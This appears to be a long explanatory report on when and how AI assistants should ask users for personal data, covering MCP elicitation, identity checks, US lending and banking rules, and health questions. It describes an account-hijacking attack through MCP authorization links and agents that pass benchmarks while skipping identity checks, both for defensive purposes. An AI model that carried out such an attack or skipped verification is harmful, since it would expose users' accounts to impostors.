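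An operator that asks for personal information to use later should give a specific purpose when it asks, such as "so I can pick your seat on future trips", rather than a vague one like "to serve you better". According to *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance*, a summary by the law firm RPC, British organizations must also document their purposes and explain them in privacy notices.

### Who sets the risk weights

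All these calculations depend on the weight given to disclosure risk. Dong and colleagues gave it none. Wang and colleagues chose their own weights, counting effort at half its nominal value and disclosure risk at a quarter. A higher weight on risk would have ruled out more of the sensitive questions, but not questions that carried no disclosure risk.

A company deploying an assistant has a conflict of interest in deciding what the assistant should ask, because it can profit from the data while its users bear most of the harm from a leak. It could give that harm little weight and still truthfully say that every question had passed a cost-benefit test.

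Users have a better claim to set the weight, but they may not know enough to do it well. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues observed that students were sometimes unsure what counted as sensitive, and that whether they disclosed a detail depended partly on how much effort it took to protect it. Using a survey average instead would assign the same risk to disclosing a pregnancy whether or not the user's employer might find out.

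As a reasonable compromise, law or an outside standard could set minimum weights that users could raise but operators could not lower. Some facts should probably be outside the calculation altogether. Krause and Horvitz describe a version of their model with a fixed limit on privacy cost that no benefit can override. Such a limit suits passwords, which an assistant should not collect in a chat however much time it would save.

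### Why simulated users may mislead

Both benchmarks that test asking for information to use later relied on simulated users, which are cheap and answer consistently. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how realistic such users are by comparing 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in an established customer-service benchmark. The models were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely objected to mistakes, which made the agents look more successful. On a 100-point scale of similarity to people, the best model scored 76, while groups of people compared with each other scored 93. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

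The ratings matter most for measuring the burden of a question. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants about the number of questions and the effort of answering them, among other things. Overall, simulated users gave more favorable ratings than people did, so a developer who relied on simulated users would probably underestimate the effort. The bias can also go the other way, because a simulated user who volunteers everything at the start leaves the agent with little to ask.

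*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, and an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), which draws on 442,516 real sessions, found that simulators that score well on existing measures of realism don't necessarily give useful feedback about agents.

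The simulated users in the two benchmarks also answered truthfully whenever an agent asked about a preference they were allowed to reveal, but participants in the King's College trial often lied to chatbots that asked intrusive questions. A false answer does more damage when an agent stores it, because it can then affect every later booking.

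## How to ask: detail, timing, reasons and channel

An assistant can ask a worthwhile question badly. To check whether its passenger qualifies for an age discount, the railway's assistant could ask for her birth date or only her age band. It could ask at the start of the chat or once she has picked a train, with or without explaining why. There are some facts it shouldn't ask for in the chat at all.

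### How much an answer reveals

Entropy puts a number on the difference between a birth date and an age band. Lagerås and Lindholm (2018), in *How to ask sensitive multiple choice questions*, use it to measure an interviewer's uncertainty about a fact *T*:

H(*T*) = −Σ Pr(*t*) × log₂ Pr(*t*),

where the sum covers every possible value *t* and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. After the person gives a reply *R*, the uncertainty that remains, H(*T* | *R*), is the privacy she has kept. The reply has revealed the difference:

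I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*).

Suppose the railway's passengers are aged 10 to 89, spread evenly over those 80 years. They have about 29,220 possible birth dates, so a birth date reveals log₂ 29,220 = 14.8 bits. The three age bands contain 20%, 43.75% and 36.25% of passengers, so an age band reveals on average 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.4375 × 1.19 + 0.3625 × 1.46 = 1.5 bits. The last column of the table shows how many people would match the answer in a city of a million with the same spread of ages.

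| Question | Average revealed | People who match |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 14.8 bits | About 34 |
| Year of birth | 6.3 bits | 12,500 |
| Under 26, 26 to 60, or over 60 | 1.5 bits | 200,000 to 437,500 |
| Discount age, yes or no | 1.0 bit | 437,500 or 562,500 |

Each bit of information about a person halves the group they could belong to, as *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* (2011) explains. About 20 bits single out one person in a city of a million, and a birth date supplies about 15 of them. If young and old passengers get the same discount, the assistant only needs to ask whether the user's age qualifies, and that yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit on average.

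The average can understate how much one person's answer reveals, though. If one passenger in 64 needs help boarding, asking about it reveals only 0.12 bits on average, because nearly everyone says no. But a passenger who says yes reveals 6 bits. Lagerås and Lindholm note that people may care more about what their own answer reveals than about the average.

Entropy also doesn't account for how close the possible values are to each other, a weakness that *Quantifying Privacy* (2014) tries to correct. Someone who knows that a user earns either $77,000 or $80,000 has as much uncertainty left, in bits, as someone who knows she earns either $50,000 or $107,000. Entropy doesn't measure sensitivity either. On average, a birth month reveals far more bits than an HIV test result, but few people would mind sharing their birth month. Entropy is therefore much more useful for comparing versions of the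 same question than for comparing questions about different things.

To get honest answers about unpopular parties in opinion polls, Lagerås and Lindholm suggested showing each voter a list of parties and asking only whether her choice was on it. This method also suits assistants well. An assistant about to recommend ibuprofen could ask whether the user takes a blood thinner, has a stomach ulcer or is in late pregnancy, and say that a single yes or no is enough. A yes rules out ibuprofen without revealing which of the three applies. This works only if every item on the list leads to the same advice.

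### When to ask

The assistant should normally ask for a fact at the step that needs it. If the railway's passenger only wants to know whether there is a train on Friday, she may leave once she finds out, and the railway will never have needed her age band. If she goes on to buy a ticket, the assistant can ask then, and she can see why it is asking.

Most of the evidence on timing comes from phone apps, which need permission to use things like the camera or the user's location. In *Explanation Beats Context* (2021), Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues asked 473 people to try mock-ups of 30 apps. Each app requested a permission either when it opened or when the user reached the feature that needed it, with or without a sentence explaining the purpose. People granted 74% of requests made when the app opened without a reason, and 92% of those made at the relevant feature with a reason.

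In the paper, asking in context raised the odds that people agreed by 48%, and giving a reason raised them by 173%, though the paper describes these as increases in the grant rate and the likelihood of agreeing. From a starting grant rate of 74%, asking in context alone would raise the rate to about 81%, and giving a reason alone would raise it to about 89%.

A higher grant rate helps the app's developer but not necessarily the user, so the researchers also asked people how well informed they felt. Asking in context made people feel better informed when the app gave no reason. When the app did give a reason, asking in context increased the number who agreed but made no significant difference to how informed people felt. This is indirect evidence for chatbots, because tapping "allow" is different from typing out a fact about oneself.

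Some questions should still come early. If a rail pass is only for people under 26, the assistant should check the user's age before she spends ten minutes choosing one. This is design advice rather than an experimental finding.

### Giving a reason

When the assistant explains why it is asking, it should tell the user what her answer will change and what happens if she doesn't give it. It could ask, "Are you under 26 or over 60? Both groups pay less. If you'd rather not say, I'll show you every fare." Whoever applied the necessity test has already written down what the answer changes, so the reason should come from that record. Operators shouldn't let the language model improvise a reason, because it can produce a plausible one for almost any question in its system prompt.

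Websites rarely give this much information. In *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (2025), Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues studied pages that ask for access to a visitor's location, camera or microphone, or for permission to send notifications. They had data on how Chrome users responded to 2,675 pages with an explanation or similar message. Only five of those pages mentioned the consequences of refusing. Another 66 described the permission as required, and 23 described it as optional.

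In the researchers' statistical models, people granted requests more often when there was an explanation, whatever its tone. Overlays that covered the page before or during the request had an even larger effect. A reason can therefore push people as well as inform them, much as warm wording can. On the few pages that called the permission optional, people granted 53% of requests, compared with 14% on the rest. The requests were for different things, so the wording may not explain the gap, but there is no sign here that calling a request optional puts people off.

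Many people won't take in the reason. When participants in the phone experiment were asked to recall an app's explanation, only 49% of their answers were correct, and 37% of participants thought the explanation came from the phone's operating system when it came from the app's developer. The assistant should keep its reason to one sentence and say which company wants the answer.

### Accepting a refusal

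If the user declines, the assistant should not ask again and should offer the best help it can without the information. This is mostly design advice, and the nearest evidence is that Chrome users reported more annoyance with sites that showed explanations both before and after the browser's own request.

Some of those sites did offer good alternatives, such as typing an address instead of sharing a location, joining a meeting without a camera, or uploading a recording instead of using the microphone. Sometimes there is no alternative. If the railway's passenger won't give her name, the assistant can't issue a ticket. It should explain this once and leave the decision to her.

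In a chat, people often refuse by ignoring the question. The assistant should treat silence as a no unless it can't continue without the answer. If the missing fact affects safety, the assistant can give a warning that covers the dangerous cases instead of repeating the question. A new task can justify a new request, for example when a passenger decides to fly to the United States and the airline needs her date of birth.

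Making it easy to refuse probably makes the operator's records more accurate too. Participants in the King's College trial often gave false answers to questions they disliked, and a clear way to decline gives people less reason to lie.

### Forms and links in the Model Context Protocol

So far, the assistant has asked its questions in the conversation, where the model receives every answer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, provides two other channels. The application the user talks to acts as the client, and each tool runs on a server, which may belong to another company. A server can request missing information from the user through a feature called elicitation.

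In form mode, a railway's server could ask for an age band as follows:

1. The client calls the server's booking tool.
2. The server finds that it needs the age band. It returns a result marked "input required", with a message explaining the request and a description of the form.
3. The client shows the form and identifies the server that is asking. The user can edit her answers before sending them, decline, or close the form.
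4. The client repeats the original call and includes her response.
5. The server finishes the booking or asks for something else.

Forms can contain only simple fields: text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and lists of choices. A list works well for age bands, and the server can mark any field as optional. But a form can still ask for too much. An example form in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) has the message "Please provide your contact information" and asks for a name, an email address and an age. The age is optional, but it isn't contact information, and the message gives no reason for requesting it.

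Servers must not use forms to request passwords, API keys (codes that let one program use another), access tokens or payment credentials. They must request these through URL mode, in which the server supplies a web address. The client shows the full address, gets the user's consent, and opens the page in a browser window that neither the client nor the model can inspect. The user enters the secret there, and the server stores it for later calls.

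The client reports one of three responses in either mode.

| Response | What the user did | What the server should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Submitted the form, or agreed to open the link | Use the answers, or check whether she has finished on the linked page |
| Decline | Explicitly refused | Offer an alternative, for example |
| Cancel | Closed the request without choosing | Ask again later, for example |

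Treating a refusal differently from a closed window is sensible, because a page that fails to load also counts as a cancellation. But people often close a window to say no, so a server that asks again after every cancellation would pester them.

### From June 2025 to July 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) at first let servers request information only through forms. The June 2025 version prohibited servers from using forms to request "sensitive information" but did not define the term. Servers therefore had no approved way to collect a password that a tool needed. Barbettini and Dawson (2025), in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, warned that without an approved way, developers would have to use workarounds such as requesting API keys through forms. They proposed sending the user to a web page instead, and the November revision of *Elicitation* (2025)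 adopted the idea.

Until the July 2026 revision described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers could send the client requests of their own. Now they can request input only by answering a call from the client with "input required", which ties each question to something the client is trying to do.

| | June 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Form | Form or link | Form or link |
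| Restricted information | "Sensitive information", undefined | Secrets and credentials, by link only | Secrets and credentials, by link only |
| Identifying the server and letting users decline | Recommended | Required | Required |
| How the server asks | Sends a request | Sends a request, or returns an error that lists the links | Returns "input required" |
| How the client learns that the user has finished on a linked page | No links | Optional notice from the server | Repeats the original call |

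Most of these changes protect users better, but the June 2025 version recommended that clients limit how often servers could ask, and the security guidance in the July 2026 version no longer includes this advice.

### Agents that need a password

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) adapts MCP's elicitation feature for requests that come from the agent itself. Agent Client Protocol (2026) announced in July that the feature was stable. It has the same two modes and three responses as MCP's version, but is stricter when a client can't open links safely. The agent must not request the secret through a form instead, and must either find another safe method or let the operation fail. Agents also must not put credentials obtained through a link into the model's context.

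Under ACP, a client that can't display a form must report an error instead of returning "decline" or "cancel", because those responses are supposed to record the user's choice. Otherwise, a developer counting refusals would include people who never saw the question.

An agent that operates a web browser can protect a user's password by handing her control at the login page and resuming once she has signed in. This keeps the password from the model only if the agent stops reading the page and taking screenshots while she types. The agent may still be able to read her messages or place an order in the open account, so she has to decide whether the task justifies that access.

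### What a separate channel can't fix

A separate channel suits passwords because the server can use them to log in and give the model only the results. But an assistant can't take a user's medicines into account when recommending a painkiller if it can't see the list. For facts like these, the assistant has to protect the user by asking a narrower question or giving a conditional answer.

MCP's restriction on forms also covers less than many users would expect. Its definition of sensitive information includes only secrets that grant access or authorize payments, so a server may use a form to ask for a diagnosis, and the client will receive the answer. A link would hide the diagnosis from the client but not from the server. A server that doesn't need the diagnosis has no reason to ask for it through either channel.

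A malicious server can send users a link to a fake login page. MCP therefore requires clients to show the full address and forbids them to open or preload it without the user's consent. Clients should also highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those with characters that imitate ordinary letters. These measures help only if the user checks the address.

Checking the link doesn't help when it is genuine. The MCP specification describes an attack in which Alice asks an honest server to connect to an outside service, and the server gives her a link for authorizing the connection. She tricks Bob, who uses the same server, into opening it. Bob sees a real page and approves access to his own account, but the server attaches that access to Alice's session, so she can use his account. To prevent this, the server must verify that the person who opens the link is the person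 who started the request, for example by checking who is signed in to the browser.

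## Customer service and finance: required questions and forbidden ones

The server in Alice's attack failed because it didn't check who had opened the link. Customer-service assistants face the same problem whenever someone types "I've moved, please send my order to this address." An assistant that asks too little may send the parcel to a thief. In finance, the law also requires some questions and forbids others, whether or not the operator finds them useful.

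### Identity checks that match the risk

Before an assistant changes an order, it has to find the right record and establish that the person typing is the customer. An order number or an email address is enough to find the record. But an order number is poor evidence of who is typing, because anyone who picks up the packing slip can read it.

The strength of the check should depend on what an impostor could do. The checks in this table are suggestions for a customer who hasn't signed in.

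| What the person wants | What an impostor could do | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's returns policy | Nothing | None |
| The company to stop selling her data | Almost nothing | Email address, to find the record |
| The location of a parcel | Learn where and when it will arrive | Order number and email address |
| A freeze on a bank card | Leave her unable to pay for a day or two | A light check, because delay helps a thief |
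| An order sent to a new address | Steal the goods | Sign-in, or a code sent to the phone number on file |
| A new phone number on a bank account | Take over the account | Sign-in through the bank's app, and an alert to the old number |

If the customer has already signed in, the assistant can skip most of these checks. The checks needed can also change during a conversation. If someone asks about returns and then wants to redirect a parcel, the assistant should check their identity when they ask for the redirect.

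### Why personal facts make weak passwords

Companies have long checked identity by asking for a birth date, a postcode or a mother's maiden name. Unlike a good password, a birth date is known to relatives, former partners and employers, and the customer can't change it if it leaks. Every company that asks for it also keeps another copy that someone could steal, so a fact becomes less reliable as proof of identity as more companies use it.

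NIST, the American standards agency, tells services that follow its digital identity guidelines not to use security questions such as the name of a first pet. A random code sent to the customer's phone is better because it expires before anyone reads the transcript, while a birth date in a transcript stays useful to a thief for decades. A con artist can still persuade a customer to read the code out.

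### Verification rules in customer-service tests

*τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used test in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The agent can look up and change database records and must follow a written policy. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify each customer by email address, or by name and ZIP code, even if the customer has supplied a user ID. The agent must also get an explicit yes from the customer before it cancels, changes, returns or exchanges anything.

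This policy requires very little personal information, which is good for a customer who wants to know where her order is. But the check uses her name and ZIP code, which are on her mail, and anyone who passes it can change her delivery address. Requiring an explicit yes prevents misunderstandings but doesn't stop an impostor, who can also say yes. The airline's policy has the agent collect each passenger's date of birth for a new booking.

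A bank's voice agent in *VAmoS Bench* (2026) follows a stricter policy. Before it shares or changes anything, the caller must give the last four digits of a card, then a name and either the address or the phone number on file. Letting the caller choose between address and phone number is sensible because she reveals one fewer fact. Still, someone who finds her wallet will probably have the card, her name and her address. That person gains little by calling if replacement cards go only to the address on file, but the check is much too weak if the caller can have them sent elsewhere.

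A high score on τ-bench doesn't show that an agent checks identity well. Seshadri and colleagues explain that an agent passes a task if the database ends up in the correct state and its replies contain the required information. When the customer is genuine, an agent that skips the identity check can leave the database in the same state as one that carries it out. The score also doesn't count unnecessary questions.

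Other tests examine verification directly. *VAmoS Bench* scores whether the agent verified the caller before acting and kept information private, and some of its 100 scenarios involve callers who put pressure on these rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes a check that flags an agent for opening an account based on a name alone, skipping required security questions or accepting weak identification. This check only catches agents that ask for too little, so an agent that demanded five details when two were enough would pass.

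In *FraudBench* (2026) the caller is a fraudster, so success may require the agent to refuse or to pass the case to a person. *FraudBench* contrasts this with τ-Knowledge, a banking test with about 700 policy documents, on which even strong models had low success rates. The customers in τ-Knowledge were legitimate, so the low scores reflect difficulty in serving them and are little evidence of how well models resist impostors.

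τ-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, is useful here too. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent stops an impostor 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Its chance of stopping eight attempts in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so an impostor who keeps calling back will probably get in. Operators should therefore enforce the check in the software that changes the account, which can refuse any request without a verified sign-in, and not rely only on the model to remember it.

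### Honda's privacy form

A company can also ask for too much in the name of security. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, 2025) announced in March 2025 that American Honda Motor had agreed to change its practices and pay a $632,500 fine. One allegation was that Honda demanded excessive personal information from people trying to exercise their privacy rights.

According to the CPPA's *Order of Decision* (2025), Honda used one web form for five kinds of request, including requests that it share less of a person's data. The form required at least eight fields, among them name, full address, email and phone number, although Honda generally needed only two pieces of information to find a person in its database.

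California law treats privacy requests differently depending on the harm an impostor could do. A company must verify the identity of anyone who asks to see, correct or delete a customer's data, because an impostor could read or destroy her records. An impostor who tells the company to stop selling her data, or to limit its use of her sensitive data, does her little or no harm, so the law forbids the company from requiring verification for those two requests. The company may ask only for what it needs to carry them out, such as an email address to find her record.

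The agency counted at least 119 people who had to give too much information between July 1 and September 23, 2023, and 20 whose requests Honda denied because it wrongly insisted on verifying their identity. Another 14 had authorized someone to act for them but still had to confirm this with Honda directly. The order attributes $382,500 of the fine to these 153 instances, or $2,500 each, the basic maximum for an unintentional violation. Honda did not admit liability, and neither admitted nor denied the findings about its form.

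The order requires Honda to separate the two kinds of request, whether they are made by phone or online. An assistant that handled these requests would presumably have to follow the same rules. An operator could repeat Honda's mistake with one line in a system prompt, such as "Always verify the customer before helping with an account or privacy request."

### What an American bank must ask

Before opening an account for an individual, an American bank must obtain four things:

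- name
- date of birth
- address, normally a home or business street address
- an identification number

These requirements come from eCFR's *§ 1020.220 Customer identification program requirements for banks*. A US citizen's identification number is a taxpayer number, usually the Social Security number. Others may give a taxpayer number or the number of a passport or similar government document. The rule covers loans as well as deposit accounts. It exists to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, so the bank needs the customer's birth date even if the date makes no difference to the service.

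Collecting these facts is separate from verifying them. The bank's verification procedures must reflect the risks of its accounts, customers and ways of opening accounts. It can examine a document such as a driver's license, or compare the customer's answers with a credit agency's records. The bank can verify the customer within a reasonable time after opening the account, and it must have a plan for customers it can't verify.

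The rule doesn't always require the bank to ask the customer. For a credit card, the bank can get the identifying information from a third party. In June 2025, several federal regulators began allowing banks to get taxpayer numbers for other accounts the same way. In both cases the customer doesn't have to type that information into a chat, but the bank still has it and must keep it for five years after the account closes.

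Banks also have to tell customers that they are requesting information to verify identity, and the rule includes a sample notice that mentions terrorism and money laundering. An assistant can give this as its reason for asking, but only for questions the rule supports. It would be lying if it told a customer that the law required her to name her favorite shops.

Whether banks must ask about citizenship has become less settled. Sanneh (2026), in *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory*, reported in June that regulators were not requiring banks to verify customers' citizenship after an executive order in May, though it was unclear how new guidance would change their expectations. In November, the Treasury's financial crimes unit proposed changing what banks collect about the people who own or control a business with an account. The proposal, which is not yet final, concerns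 immigration status and how often banks must collect the information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). For personal accounts, a taxpayer number satisfies the identification rule for both citizens and non-citizens, so an assistant that has one doesn't need to ask about citizenship to meet that rule.

### The same facts on a warning list

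On November 9, 2026, New York's consumer protection officials advised people not to share certain information with chatbots. *New York warns against sharing private information with AI chatbots* (2026) reports that their list includes names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. A bank must collect these same four facts from most Americans.

A bank can avoid putting customers in this position by having its assistant send them to a secure page outside the chat, as it would for a password. The warning is too broad for most other tasks. For example, a company needs a customer's name and address to deliver an order.

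The officials also warned against sharing credit card details. Card companies' contracts require businesses to follow the payment card industry's own standard, PCI DSS. It prohibits most businesses from keeping a card's security code, PIN, or full magnetic stripe or chip data after the bank has authorized a payment, even encrypted. A business may keep the card number if it needs it, but must make the stored number unreadable.

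A shop's assistant that asks for a security code in a chat will probably break this rule, because chat software usually saves what people type. Deleting the code from the transcript later may not remove it from logs or backups. The assistant should send the customer to a payment page and receive only confirmation of the payment and perhaps the card's last four digits. It can then ask "Shall I refund the card ending in 4417?" without asking for the number again.

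### What an investment recommendation depends on

An assistant that recommends investments can do harm by asking too few questions. Suppose a woman has $20,000 and asks whether to put it in a fund that tracks the stock market. This could be a good choice if she is saving for retirement, but if she needs the money for a house deposit next spring, a fall in the market could leave her without enough to buy the house.

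In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to take a retail customer's investment profile into account when they recommend an investment. The profile includes:

- age
- other investments
- financial situation and needs
- tax status
- investment objectives and experience
- when the customer will need the money, and how much she may need at short notice
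- tolerance for risk

A general-purpose assistant is not normally a registered broker, and whether these duties could apply to it depends on what it does and for whom. The list is still a good guide to what can make a recommendation wrong, but it isn't a reason to ask about everything at once. If the woman says she needs all the money next spring, the assistant can suggest a savings account without asking about her tax status or her experience with shares.

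The assistant rarely needs exact figures either. It can ask, "Could you cover three months of expenses without this money?" and learn what matters about the user's finances without asking for her salary or bank balance. A general explanation of how index funds work needs no personal facts.

### What a lender may not ask

American lenders may ask for almost any information, with some important exceptions. Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, limits what they can ask in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*.

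| Subject | Rule for lenders | Main exceptions or permitted alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Race, color, religion, national origin, sex | May not ask | Data that the law requires for monitoring; tests of the lender's own compliance; some special credit programs |
| Marital status | May not ask someone applying alone for an unsecured loan | Applicants who live in a community property state, or rely on property there to repay |
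| Spouse or former spouse | May not ask | A spouse who will use the account or share the debt, or whose income will help repay it |
| Birth control, ability or plans to have children | May not ask | Number and ages of dependents, if the lender asks without regard to sex or marital status |
| Alimony and child support | May ask only after explaining that she need not reveal this income unless she wants it counted | Specific questions about other income, such as salary, need no explanation |
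| Immigration status | May ask | Not applicable |

In a community property state, such as Texas or California, spouses jointly own most of what either earns during the marriage. A lender allowed to ask about marital status for a loan can use only the words "married", "unmarried" and "separated".

As an exception to the ban on asking about race, lenders generally have to ask mortgage applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor discrimination. An assistant might therefore be legally required to ask a mortgage applicant about race, though it would break the law by asking someone who wanted a personal loan. If a bank offers both, its system prompt needs to limit the question to mortgages rather than ban it outright, have the assistant explain the monitoring purpose, and keep the answer out of the credit decision.

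Regulation B also lets a lender ask for a title such as Ms. or Mr. if the form makes clear that answering is optional. SNCF Connect is in a similar position after its court case in France.

### What changed in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives July 21 as the effective date. The amending text in the Federal Register does not change the section on prohibited questions, so the limits in the table still apply.

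Under the amendments, Regulation B no longer treats a neutral lending policy as discriminatory just because it has worse effects on one group. Suppose a lender's assistant asks every applicant for a ZIP code, and the lender's model gives lower scores to areas where mostly Black families live. The lender violates the amended rule if it intentionally designed or used the ZIP code as a stand-in for race, but not because of the unequal results alone. Banning a question about race therefore protects applicants less than it did when regulators could also consider the effects of the other questions.

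The CFPB also narrowed the rule against discouraging people from applying, but the rule still covers some things a chatbot might do. Its examples of prohibited conduct include using interview scripts that discourage people on a prohibited basis, and a system prompt could easily be such a script. Another example is telling a man not to bother applying after he says he is retired.

Special credit programs run by for-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, which removes one reason to ask about these traits. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule in May reduced the data lenders must collect from small businesses. It dropped detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity and a question about whether a business is LGBTQIA+-owned.

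In October, two organizations sued over the April changes. Their case concerns unequal effects, discouragement and special credit programs (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Even if they win, the list of prohibited questions will stay the same.

A lender in the European Union needs a reason for each question it asks, while an American lender may ask any question that isn't prohibited. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, a lender must assess a borrower's ability to repay, using information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. It can't use the GDPR's special categories of data or get information from social networks. Marital status isn't a special category, so the directive doesn't specifically prohibit asking about it, although Regulation B often does.

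### A loan inquiry that becomes an application

Suppose a woman in Ohio asks a bank's assistant what an $8,000 personal loan would cost each month. She has no account there, and the loan would be unsecured and in her name only.

The assistant first asks how long she would take to repay, which is useful because the monthly cost depends on it. It could also show her two examples. At 11% interest, she would pay about $262 a month for three years or $174 a month for five, and the longer loan would cost about $1,000 more in total. The assistant doesn't need her name or phone number at this point.

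She then asks whether everyone pays 11%. The rate depends on credit history, so it helps to ask which of four score ranges she is in. The bank can ask this without turning her inquiry into an application. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the official interpretation of Regulation B, gives the example of a loan officer who asks for a car's make and price and the size of the down payment, then quotes a rate.

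Next she says that she earns $52,000 and asks whether she would qualify. If the assistant describes the bank's general requirements and offers her an application, she has still only made an inquiry. If it evaluates her income, decides that the bank would turn her down and tells her so, the bank has treated her inquiry as an application, and Regulation B requires it to notify her of the decision. The test is how the lender responds rather than what the customer says, so an assistant trying to be helpful could make a formal credit decision by accident.

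The assistant offers her an application, and she accepts. The bank now needs the four facts the identification rule requires. It also needs her income and debts, because its lending policy uses them, and Regulation B lets lenders decide what financial information to require. But the assistant no longer needs to ask for her credit score, since the bank will get her credit report.

The assistant can ask the applicant how many dependents she has and how old they are if the bank uses living costs to judge what applicants can afford and asks everyone on the same terms. It can't ask whether she is married or plans to have children.

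| Question | General information | Formal application |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment period | Useful | Required for the loan |
| Credit score range | Useful | Unnecessary |
| Name, address, date of birth, taxpayer number | Unnecessary | Required by law |
| Income and debts | Unnecessary | Required by the bank's policy |
| Number and ages of dependents | Unnecessary | Useful if living costs affect the decision |
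| Marital status | Unnecessary and legally risky | Unlawful |
| Plans for children | Unnecessary and legally risky | Unlawful |
| Race or religion | Unnecessary and legally risky | Unlawful |

The last three questions are risky even before she applies, because the prohibition covers questions asked "in connection with a credit transaction", and a court might decide that this includes questions asked before an application. The bank would gain nothing by taking that risk. If she lived in Texas, the bank could ask about her marital status once she applied.

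She might also volunteer that she is pregnant. The bank should keep this out of the credit decision because, under the official interpretation, lenders can't judge creditworthiness using information they are barred from obtaining.

Now suppose she asks a general-purpose assistant whether she can afford the loan. The assistant isn't the lender, and her plans matter because a year of parental leave could make the payments unaffordable. A good question would be "Do you expect your income or expenses to change much over the next three years?" This covers parental leave, retirement and an expiring work contract, and she can give a figure without explaining the cause. An assistant that never raised the subject might encourage her to take on a debt she couldn't repay.

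The law is less clear if that assistant also chooses lenders for her. Regulation B treats people who refer applicants to lenders, or offer to select lenders for them, as creditors for certain purposes, so they must follow the general rules against discrimination and discouragement. The interpretation's examples are people such as car dealers and estate agents, but the provision could plausibly also cover a chatbot company that matched users with lenders.

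### Linking a bank account instead of answering

An assistant can also get financial information by connecting to the user's accounts. On May 15, 2026, OpenAI introduced this feature in ChatGPT as a preview for American Pro subscribers. It uses Plaid, a company that connects apps to financial institutions. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026), the feature supports more than 12,000 institutions, and users can connect bank accounts, credit cards and investments. ChatGPT then shows their spending, subscriptions, upcoming payments and investment performance, and answers questions about them.

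The feature has an obvious appeal for someone who wants a budget but doesn't know what she spends on food, because going through a year of statements would take her an evening. *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, by Plaid's chief technology officer (Robinson, 2026), presents the feature as a way to go beyond generic guidance. Plaid has a commercial interest in saying so, but Robinson is probably right that many people get vague advice because they don't have their figures to hand.

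Other tasks need much less information. One of Robinson's examples is asking how to pay off debt faster. Suppose a user has two credit cards, one charging 24% interest a year and the other 18%. Each $100 she pays off the first card saves her about $2 a month in interest, compared with $1.50 for the second. She should make the minimum payments on both and put any spare money toward the first. The assistant can give that advice knowing only the two interest rates, without access to her accounts.

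If she links her accounts instead, the assistant may receive far more information than it would reasonably ask for to help with a credit card. Someone who makes 60 payments a month creates 720 records in a year. Those records could include payments to a fertility clinic, a mosque, a trade union and a divorce lawyer, as well as the names of friends who split a restaurant bill with her.

Account data could reveal facts that a lender isn't allowed to request. Regulation B permits some questions about finances, such as who else is responsible for a debt, even though the answers may indirectly disclose marital status. A full transaction history reveals much more. A lender that uses linked accounts should therefore extract the income and debt figures it needs and keep payees' names out of both the chat and the credit model.

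Linked accounts also don't show whether she wants to buy a house next year, how she would feel about losing a fifth of her savings, or whether her job is safe. She may have another account she hasn't linked, or owe her brother $5,000. If the assistant assumes the data is complete, it may stop asking too early. In an investment profile, account data can help with her other investments and her financial situation, but she has to supply her objectives and risk tolerance herself.

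An OpenAI post quoted by Thurrott describes users asking questions "based on the information they choose to connect". This choice is most useful if the assistant helps users make it. For the question about two credit cards, it could suggest typing in the interest rates. For a monthly budget, it could suggest linking the account she uses for everyday spending but not her investments. Before recommending anything, it should ask whether she has other debts or accounts that would change the advice.

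## Health: when failing to ask does the harm

In a shop or a bank, an assistant should ask personal questions only when it has a reason to. When someone describes a symptom and wants to know what to do, asking should be the default, because the same symptom can call for very different advice for different people.

A healthy 30-year-old with a temperature of 38.5°C can usually rest and drink plenty of fluids. A six-week-old baby with that temperature needs a doctor urgently, and so does someone on chemotherapy, whose body may be unable to fight an infection. A traveler just back from a country with malaria needs a blood test the same day. An assistant that assumes every question about fever concerns a healthy 30-year-old will usually give the right advice, but that advice could be disastrous for the other three.

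Failing to ask does harm only when the advice depends on the person. An assistant doesn't need a user's age to explain how vaccines work, and it hardly ever needs the name of her employer to answer a medical question.

### What happened when 1,298 people consulted a chatbot

People often don't know which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much difference this makes. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

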